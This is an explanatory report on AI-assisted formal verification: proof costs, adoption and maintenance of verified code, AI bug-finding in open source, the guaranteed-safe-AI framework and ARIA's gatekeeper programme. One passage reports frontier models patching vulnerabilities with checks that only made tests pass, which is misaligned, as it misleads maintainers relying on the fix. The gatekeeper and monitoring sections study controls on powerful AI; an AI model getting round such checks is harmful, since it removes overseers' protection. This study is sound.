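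It is also uncertain what a proof for OpenSSL would cover. If the theorems are like those for the 123 libraries, it would rule out crashes and memory errors on the paths that OpenSSL's test harnesses exercise, but not mistakes in the encryption. The $220,000 price is for one release on one processor. With three processors, four releases a year, and no reuse between proofs, the cost would be $2.6 million a year, or $165 for each dependent package. Reuse should lower that a lot, but nobody has yet measured by how much for a library of this size.

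The Nix collection also contains large programs such as web browsers, which run many threads and load other code as they start. The libraries that Claude verified do neither. Verifying 95% of the machine code, rather than 95% of the packages, presumably means verifying many of these large programs. Seven doublings in proof search would not by themselves provide a machine model that covers threads, or a harness that defines what a browser should do. The OpenSSL estimate is for work much closer to what agents have already done. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the corrected figure would still be below the cost of seL4's proof at ordinary salaries.

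### Proof costs compared with losses from bugs

Even the higher prices look small beside estimates of the cost of cybercrime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, and $134 million is about 0.8% of that. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, projected a worldwide cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, but that figure includes lost productivity and reputational damage and is much harder to check.

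These totals are a poor measure of what proofs could save. More than half of the FBI's figure came from investment fraud and fake business emails, which deceive people and don't require a software bug. Attackers also use stolen passwords and badly configured systems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, but that is a share of the vulnerabilities, not of the losses. Verifying the whole Nix collection might prevent losses worth many times its price, but the cybercrime totals aren't evidence that it would.

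The comparison is more useful for a single program. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* asks when proving a system correct costs less than carrying the risk of not having done so, and answers that for most software it does not. Nethermind sells proofs for cryptographic systems used with the Ethereum blockchain, and acknowledges its interest, which makes this answer more credible. A simple version of the test is that a proof is worth buying if

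cost of the proof < (reduction in the probability of a loss) × (size of the loss).

Nethermind's example of a large loss is Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange from which attackers took about $128 million. Suppose that verifying such a system costs $220,000. The proof pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a loss that size by 0.17 percentage points, provided that the theorem covers the kind of bug the attackers would use. For a system whose worst loss is $1 million, the proof has to lower the probability by 22 points, which is more than most programs could gain. If proof search accounts for 80% of the cost and becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to about $46,000, but the system with $1 million at risk still needs a reduction of 4.6 points.

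## Evidence on adoption and upkeep

Verified software can go almost unused for years after its proof is finished. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, few people adopted it, while OpenSSL, which has no such proof, remained far more popular. The two libraries offer different sets of functions, so developers who wanted to switch would have had to rewrite the parts of their applications that call OpenSSL.

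### Why old programs stay in use

Lock-in comes from the work and knowledge that build up around a program. Other programs call its functions by name, and staff know its commands and its faults. Regulators may have approved one exact version, and engineers may have tuned it to particular hardware. None of this makes the old design better, but anyone who replaces it has to pay to update the other programs, retrain staff, and repeat any approval and tuning.

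A cheaper replacement doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a replacement costs D to build, and each of N users would save b in damage from bugs but pay s to switch. For all users together, the replacement is worthwhile if

N × b > D + N × s.

A user who gets the replacement for free ignores D and switches only if b > s. If switching costs a company $30,000 and saves it $10,000, the company will keep the old program no matter how cheaply AI can build the new one.

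The reply is that AI lowers s too. Agents that can port a whole program in days can also port the code that calls it, or write an adapter that accepts calls meant for OpenSSL and passes them to a verified library. Adapters need care, though, because most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in this kind of connecting code. An agent could prove the adapter correct, but someone would first have to define what OpenSSL's functions do, including any quirks that applications rely on.

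Old languages make migration harder. Banks and governments still run a lot of COBOL, and every vendor's version has its own extensions. In the 1990s, researchers who tried to define the language formally said their definition covered only 40% of it. Without a full definition, nobody can prove that a modern rewrite behaves the same as the original.

| Barrier | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
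| Interface | applications written for OpenSSL cannot call miTLS | write an adapter or port the applications |
| Speed | CompCert's code runs slower than GCC's | prove more optimisations |
| Build tools | verified code may need a different compiler | rework the build |
| Familiarity | developers struggle to change code whose proofs they can't read | explain and repair the proofs |
| Certification | a changed version needs fresh approval | prepare the evidence |
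| Hardware | a machine-code proof covers one kind of processor | prove it again for another |

AI helps least with certification, because an outside body makes the decision. US federal agencies, for example, may protect sensitive data only with cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140, and changing a module's code means updating its validation. Operators of critical infrastructure can also be slow to install even urgent security patches. The argument that AI will make switching easier is therefore convincing where switching is mostly programming work, but much weaker where it depends mostly on approval and habit.

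### Verified cryptography in Firefox, Linux and Python

Verified code has spread furthest in cryptography. In *HACL*, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues present a library of encryption, hashing and signature functions. They wrote it in F*, a language built for proofs, and compiled it to readable C. They proved that the functions compute what the published standards require, are memory-safe, and resist some timing attacks. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that Firefox and Linux both use code from the library.

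These functions were easy to swap in. A hash function takes a block of bytes and returns a short fingerprint. A public standard fixes the answer for every input, so a verified version must give exactly the same results as the old one, which leaves little room for quirks. Developers can keep the function's name and arguments and replace only the code inside. With verified assembly code added, the library is also at least as fast as the best unverified ones.

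Even so, the generated code didn't follow the Firefox developers' conventions for naming, formatting and comments. This is one of the smaller barriers, but it matters to people who have to review the code.

Chrome and Android also use verified cryptography, and Amazon's cryptographic library for its cloud services includes verified assembly routines. Speed can be a reason to adopt proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services often found that fixing bugs exposed by verification made their code faster. The proofs also gave them confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

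Python uses verified code less than its presence on a list of users would suggest. According to a note in CPython's repository, the verified version of HMAC, a method of checking that nobody has altered a message, runs only when OpenSSL's version is unavailable or disabled. Most Python programs that use HMAC presumably still run OpenSSL's code.

In all these cases, a few developers switched on behalf of millions of users, most of whom never noticed. Verified code can overcome lock-in this way because users don't have to do anything. But the developers who maintain each project need time to review and accept the change.

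### Few maintainers, many reports

Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a count by a Reddit user, who checked who had written every change to 23 core projects, including xz, sudo and bash. The user found that 11 of them, also nearly half, depended on one or two people.

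That list is short and hand-picked, but a broader survey, Census III, found a similar pattern. In 64% of the most used projects, four or fewer developers write 80% of the changes, according to the summary in Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026). One resignation can leave such a project with no maintainer. *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (Posch, 2025) describes how this briefly happened to a widely used XML library when its only maintainer stepped down.

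AI has added to open-source maintainers' work. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more code to review while many projects lack reliable funding. It also covers a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI submissions affected large projects most, and maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

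The best numbers on how much maintainers can absorb come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for security flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
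| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a neat sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside check.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower count from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, with 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 include only those with the status "fixed". The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 12% if the 629 are counted and 4% if only the 217 are.

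Both shares are low partly because many of the reports were new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in the eight weeks before the count. Over the same period, Anthropic marked only 15 more flaws as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the result a staggering failure. That seems too harsh for a project that has led to at least 629 fixes, but it is finding flaws much faster than they are being fixed. Anthropic says that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

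The quality of the reports matters as well as their number. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were still undecided. Since late October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed as public issues, because there were too many to handle privately.

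Carefully checking AI findings before reporting them seems to help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small scanning project, which confirms every finding before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

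AI can write fixes too, but maintainers can't accept them unchecked. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the patches fully worked. The models often blocked only some of the ways to trigger the bug, added checks that made the tests pass but left the cause in place, or changed the program's behaviour elsewhere. The six cases were chosen to be hard, though, and newer models may do better.

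Proofs could help with exactly these failures. For a crash, an agent could send a patch with two theorems:

1. For every input x, new(x) exits normally.
2. For every input x that old(x) handles safely, new(x) = old(x).

The first theorem rules out a partial fix, and the second rules out an accidental change. The maintainer would still read the patch, but would no longer have to trace every path through the code. But a maintainer who has never used a proof assistant may see a patch with two theorems and thousands of lines of Lean as one more unwelcome AI submission. Somebody the maintainer trusts would have to vouch for the setup, at least at first.

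### Keeping a proof valid when the code changes

A project that accepts a proof also has to maintain it or let it lapse. How much work maintenance takes depends on how the code changes. If developers correct the overflow in `(low + high) / 2` in the binary search function, the postcondition and the loop invariant stay the same, and an agent only has to prove again that `mid` lies between `low` and `high`.

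If they decide that `search` should return the first match when the key appears several times, the postcondition needs an extra clause requiring every element before `result` to be smaller than the key. The loop can no longer stop as soon as it finds a match, and the invariant has to allow elements to the right of `high` to equal the key. An agent can work out the new invariant, but a person has to approve the new postcondition.

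An update to the compiler or the proof assistant can also break a proof when nobody has touched the program.

Python's developers leave the upkeep of HACL* to its authors and never edit the verified files by hand. A script fetches each new version and makes any adjustments Python needs. These adjustments should be kept small because the proof doesn't cover them. In October 2025, the developers used this method to fix a memory leak in the HMAC code. A memory leak wastes memory by failing to release it after use, but it doesn't violate memory safety. The arrangement works as long as specialists keep maintaining the verified code. In the case of seL4's timing analysis, the specialists stopped maintaining it.

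AI agents could take over much of the work of maintaining proofs. They have already repaired proofs during the liblzma project and during work to speed up the Lean version of CompCert, but neither case involved years of ordinary maintenance, with new features, urgent fixes and contributors who know nothing about proofs. A better test would replay several years of a library's past changes, have an agent repair the proof after each one, and count how often the agent needed human help.

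The specification may need fewer changes than expected. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that as a codebase grows, much of the work on new features transforms existing ones without changing what they mean, so the specification for the new code follows easily from the old one. This is clearly right for a faster version of an existing function. The argument is less helpful when a media player has to support a new video format, because nothing in the old specification describes that format.

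Someone outside the project can also maintain the proof. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled programs, so a company or a Linux distribution could re-prove each release without the maintainers having to learn Rocq. The maintainers would only have to accept bug fixes. But users might install a release days or weeks before its proof was ready.

### Who has a reason to pay

The strongest new incentive to verify software is that AI also helps attackers. The Atlantic Council writes that the cost of finding and exploiting a vulnerability collapsed within months. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

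*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that works on formal verification, argues that defenders can't keep up by patching, because they have to find every bug and an attacker needs only one good one. It cites Firefox, where Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

Firefox could also support the opposite conclusion, that a project may become safe enough without proofs if AI can find nearly all the bugs worth exploiting and the project fixes them. But Mozilla has a large paid team, and a library with one maintainer might never catch up. A search also can't rule out further bugs, as a proof can. The danger from bugs found by AI is hard to measure so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws Anthropic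 has found are still secret, so this count is weak evidence of what will happen when attackers find them independently.

Everyone who uses OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but it may not find a buyer because no single company has much reason to pay for it. Voluntary funding is small. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu describes the Open Source Pledge, which asks companies to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer the company employs. The pledge has raised $7.2 million in about two years, roughly a twentieth of Theorem's forecast price for the Nix collection.

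Free services can fill part of the gap. Anthropic doesn't charge projects for its scanner, and Theorem has made a free offer to open-source projects. Maintainers still have to review the results.

Companies that want to fund the software they depend on often don't know whom to pay. Miricioiu found that software can contain compiled copies of other programs that aren't listed as dependencies. This also hinders adoption, because a verified version of a library won't replace the copies nobody knows about.

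Law may do more than voluntary funding. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their digital products, including any open-source components. Since September 2026, they have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From December 2027, they must also ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive on product liability also lets people claim compensation for some kinds of damage from defective software.

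Neither law requires proofs, and both largely exempt unpaid volunteers. But they shift some of the cost of bugs from users to the companies that sell the software, which changes the calculation that Kleppmann blamed for the scarcity of proofs. AI bug-finding strengthens this effect, because each flaw it finds becomes a known vulnerability that a manufacturer has to deal with. Many companies will probably comply by scanning for flaws and patching them quickly, since they know these methods better than proofs.

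Certification rules can encourage or discourage a switch to verified software. In aviation, a supplement to the main software standard, called DO-333, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, which can offset part of the cost of the proofs. The same system also makes developers reluctant to change software once it has approval.

### Whether verified old software will still be replaced

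In-place verification has a large advantage because users keep the same program. It may also weaken the case for replacing that program. Suppose bugs in an old library would cost a company $50,000 over the library's life, and switching to a fully verified replacement would cost $30,000. The company should switch. But if an in-place proof rules out memory errors, and these account for 70% of the damage, the same as their estimated share of vulnerabilities, the replacement can save at most $15,000 and the company should keep the old library.

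In this example, the company is right to keep the old design, because it gets most of the safety of a replacement with none of the disruption. The result would be worse if people mistook a narrow theorem for a broad one. A company told only that its library was "verified" might cancel a replacement it still needed.

Some weaknesses can't be fixed in place because they are part of the design. On an ordinary operating system, one faulty driver can expose the whole system, and proving the image and compression libraries free of crashes doesn't change that. The HACMS quadcopter withstood attackers inside its Linux partition because its builders had put a different kernel underneath Linux.

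Verifying old code in place can also make replacing it cheaper, because the work produces a machine model, a specification and a list of bugs that a new version must not copy. On balance, small libraries that process files will probably be verified in place before they are replaced, and this will probably delay their replacement. Cryptographic functions are an exception because they cost so little to replace.

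Kleppmann argues that AI-written code creates demand for verification, because having the AI prove its code correct would be better than having people review it. A team that starts a new program this way has no users to keep, no existing interface to match and no approval to renew. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects start-ups and new projects to adopt verification more easily than organisations with old code.

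## Proposals for provably safe AI, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Some researchers propose letting a powerful AI system act only when a machine-checked proof shows that its actions stay within stated limits. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed a version of this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Two years later, it had turned the programme towards verified software.

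### Proofs as limits on powerful AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. As with AI-written Lean proofs, people could therefore accept a program or plan from an AI system they distrust, as long as it comes with a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build this requirement into hardware. A chip would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with the chip's rules, and a drone would take off only after checking a proof that its flight was safe. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. Downloading an open model wouldn't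 help the terrorists, because the chips wouldn't run it without a proof.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, having AI turn these into ordinary code with a proof, and deploying only the code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) presents AI-written verified code as an alternative to deploying neural networks, and describes a project to apply it to the Signal messaging app. Tegmark also conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. If true, this might make smarter systems easier to control.

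The proposal would also legally require developers to prove that a potentially harmful AI system meets safety standards before deploying it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. Some requirements would be much harder to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

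### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader family of approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
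- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how well the system satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

A policy π is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Given a world model m, the specification assigns the policy a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies within a permitted range.

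Ordinary software verification fits this definition. Two of the paper's examples are translating C into Rust and replacing old programs with verified ones. For a translation, the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, whereas an AI system that acts in the physical world needs a model of the relevant part of that world.

Such a model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can give an event a probability when they know how often it happens. If they know only what is possible, they can give a range, and the proof must then hold for every value in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such ranges for human behaviour, because no model that people can understand predicts it accurately.

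They accept several strengths of guarantee, and rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier may do no more than search through possible failures, but can bound what it has left unexamined. Ordinary tests fall short because they assume people will use the system roughly as the testers did. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

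### A worked example: balancing a power grid

ARIA's original plan named electricity grids as a possible demonstration. Here is a toy version, with invented numbers. Every five minutes, an AI system adjusts the output of some batteries to keep supply close to demand. Let d be the surplus of supply over demand in megawatts (MW), which is negative in a shortage, and let u be the change the AI makes. The world model consists of three assumptions:

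1. The AI can raise or lower the batteries' output by up to 100 MW at each step.
2. Before the next step, weather and customers shift the surplus by up to 80 MW in either direction.
3. At each step, there is a chance of at most one in 10 million that a power station fails and causes a larger shift.

The specification is that, over a day, the probability of a surplus or shortage above 100 MW is at most one in 10,000.

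A simple check on the AI's proposals is enough to guarantee this. It lets a change through only if

−20 ≤ d + u ≤ 20.

Unless a power station fails, the next surplus or shortage is then at most 20 + 80 = 100 MW. The batteries can always bring that back to zero, so a permitted change also exists at the next step. The argument has the same form as the loop invariant for binary search. If the surplus is 60 MW, the AI may choose any change from −80 to −40 MW, whichever is cheapest. If it proposes −30 MW, the check blocks the change and a backup controller applies −60 MW instead.

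A day has 288 steps, so the probability of breaking the limit is at most 288 × 0.0000001 = 0.0000288, or about one in 35,000. This satisfies the specification. The proof holds for any method of choosing u, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands.

The proof holds only if the world model is right, and this one isn't. It leaves out the fact that batteries run flat. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for those n steps holds in reality with probability at least

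(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the chance that the model fails at some point in the day is about 0.000288. Adding the earlier 0.0000288 gives a total risk of roughly one in 3,200, about three times the permitted risk. To satisfy the specification, ε would have to be below about one in four million.

No proof can supply that figure. If engineers relied only on one grid's records, they would need about 12 million steps without an exception, or roughly 115 years of data, to be 95% confident of it. They could instead assume larger shifts, which makes the model less likely to be wrong but leaves the AI less freedom. With shifts of up to 90 MW, the check could allow only 10 MW on either side of zero. With shifts above 100 MW, no action would be provably safe.

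Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. They also suggest guaranteeing safety only for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

A limit in megawatts is much easier to specify than harm. Under the paper's proposed definition, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the AI cuts off one district to save the rest of the grid, when it could have cut off another. The AI has harmed that district if the default is a normal supply of electricity, but not if the default is the regional blackout that would otherwise have happened. Someone has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition only as a starting point.

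### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

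Biology is harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data to start a simulation of a human body is also out of reach. Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

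Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a narrower requirement, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, since a machine could compare each order with a list without anyone having to simulate a body. It would not protect against a new virus that wasn't on the list. In the same paper, they propose a bound on the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, but Dickson's objection to that looks decisive for now.

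They have three replies to the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the grid example. Second, if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, its existence would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and critics can challenge them.

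The second reply is the least convincing, because a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The third is right, but it only shows that the other approaches have no guarantee either. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

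Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the framework allows specifications that permit a small probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper, though Tegmark and Omohundro's language was closer to what Dickson describes. The calculated probability is still unreliable if it comes from a bad model.

Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It calls Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the most substantive written or recorded critiques. In the discussion below it, one critic asked how anyone could model human psychology broadly enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. For the grid, it is enough to assume a range of human behaviour, because people affect the grid only through the electricity they use, which has limits. For a chatbot,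 the range would have to cover everything a person might do after reading an answer, including terrible things, so no answer could be proved safe. The approach therefore suits systems that people affect only through a few measurable quantities, which excludes many of the most common uses of AI.

Another critic wrote that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. This is a good argument against the word "guaranteed", but a system does need monitoring when the proof about it depends on a model.

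Even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to know that the proof applies to the machine in front of them. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tamper-detecting hardware, which both papers propose, could reduce the need for inspections but would still require trusting its manufacturer.

Better AI may not remove these obstacles. Dickson expected it to help with proving theorems but saw little sign that it would help with modelling the physical world. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with this because they concern mathematics and programs, which can be defined exactly. Hatfield-Dodds adds that ordinary verified code won't outperform neural networks at what they do best, so people will keep using neural networks and need other ways to make them safe.

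Even some people who fear superintelligent AI don't ask for a proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", because any such proof could fail if we are wrong about how the real world works.

### ARIA's gatekeeper plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to test the framework on something valuable. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. A backup controller would take over whenever verification failed.

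By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Each of the programme's three technical areas was supposed to refute a sceptical claim:

| Technical area | Claim to refute |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding (languages and tools) | nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
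| Machine learning | AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete |
| Applications | nobody would use it even if it could |

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work.

The plan also had a political aim, based on a simplified game-theory model. In this model, countries and companies each prefer to race ahead if they believe the safe route would take 30 years and earn 3% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Dalrymple argued that if the route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5%, each could rationally follow it, provided the others did too. A successful demonstration would make those better numbers believable. The thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how governments would respond.

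### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. It had funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months developing full proposals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says that shortly before applications closed, he thought ARIA would probably select none of them. The last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund to arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

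ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems but let the first-phase projects finish. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems people choose to put behind it. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware rules would restrain the others too, but would need global standards.

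Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* and gave two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million from machine learning to tooling. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

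The new goal is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents build models and proofs together. It would store programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Other tools would help people write and audit the specifications. Energy, transport and medical devices are still possible later uses. Ammann's list of unsolved problems includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can know which system a proof is about.

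This history doesn't show whether the original theory was right. Neither of ARIA's reasons came from a failed attempt to model a power grid. ARIA never made the machine-learning award or ran the second phase of applications, so nobody has tested the complete gatekeeper. The history is better evidence against the plan's timetable and political strategy, which both depended on AI progressing slowly enough.

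The choice of software also suggests what is practical. The programme's own leaders chose it when they looked for results they could achieve quickly, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds also expected formal verification to be useful there. This is weak evidence, because the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks would have been a good reason to choose software even if modelling a power grid were easy.

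### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published on 20 May, offers £20 million for verified security software. ARIA argues that software can favour the defender. An attacker who can only send data to a program succeeds by making it do something its designers didn't intend. If a specification covers everything the program should do, and a proof shows that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. The argument doesn't cover attacks through deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks such as timing.

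The call provides for three to six "Blue Teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "Red Team" to attack their work. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the Red Team spends a week trying to break it, and the Blue Teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration had been a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

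The design resembles that of HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. ARIA wants a Red Team because a proof can't show that its specification, threat model and assumptions are right. Independent attackers who can watch the whole development process should provide better evidence than developers' own tests. But like HACMS, the call doesn't include a comparison team that works without proofs.

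ARIA had intended to tell the first successful applicants by the end of July 2026 and for work to start on 1 September. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said they would be announced "in the coming months" and listed no winners. Further Blue Teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027, a month before the programme itself is due to end. A team that started in September 2026 would have time for about eight cycles, and one that starts in February 2027 would have time for about five.

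## What can be proved about AI components

Most of an AI system is ordinary software. A chatbot depends on code that trains its neural network, code that runs the network on graphics processors, a sandbox for the programs it writes, and rules about which files and accounts it may use. People can specify what this software should do and prove that it does it. The network itself is harder to verify, because its behaviour comes from learned numbers that nobody wrote.

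### The code around the network

Some verification methods apply directly to AI components. The seL4 partition that confined the attackers on the HACMS quadcopter could also confine an AI agent, and verified encryption can protect a model's weights as they move between machines.

GPU kernels are more specific to AI. They are small programs that run on a graphics processor, usually as thousands of parallel threads. Companies spend so much running them that they increasingly ask language models for faster versions. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, the first tool that proves two GPU kernels equivalent. It handles matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, which account for most of the computation in today's neural networks. In *ProofWright* (2025), language-model agents prove that a generated GPU kernel is memory-safe,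 that its threads do not interfere with one another, and that it matches its original description.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes proofs that include the details of computer arithmetic. The researchers took 30 operations written in PyTorch, the usual language for defining neural networks, and had AI agents write a GPU kernel for each and try to complete two proofs about it. The first proof, in Lean, shows that a sequential version of the kernel gives exactly the same 32-bit result as the PyTorch definition on every input. The second, in the verifier VerCors, covers memory safety and interference between threads. With Claude Opus 5, the agents completed the first proof for all 30 operations, the second for 23, and both in the same attempt for 22. With GPT-5.6 Terra, they completed both for 11.

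Opus 5 never completed the VerCors proof for seven operations, all of which involved matrix multiplication, where networks do most of their computing. These GPU kernels may still be safe. In another case, which the agent later resolved, the code was correct from the start and the agent only had to state the buffer sizes.

The Lean proofs revealed errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra used a function that returns the larger of two numbers but ignores "not a number", the value a computer produces when a calculation fails. PyTorch passes that value on, so people notice the failure, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra's version could hide it.

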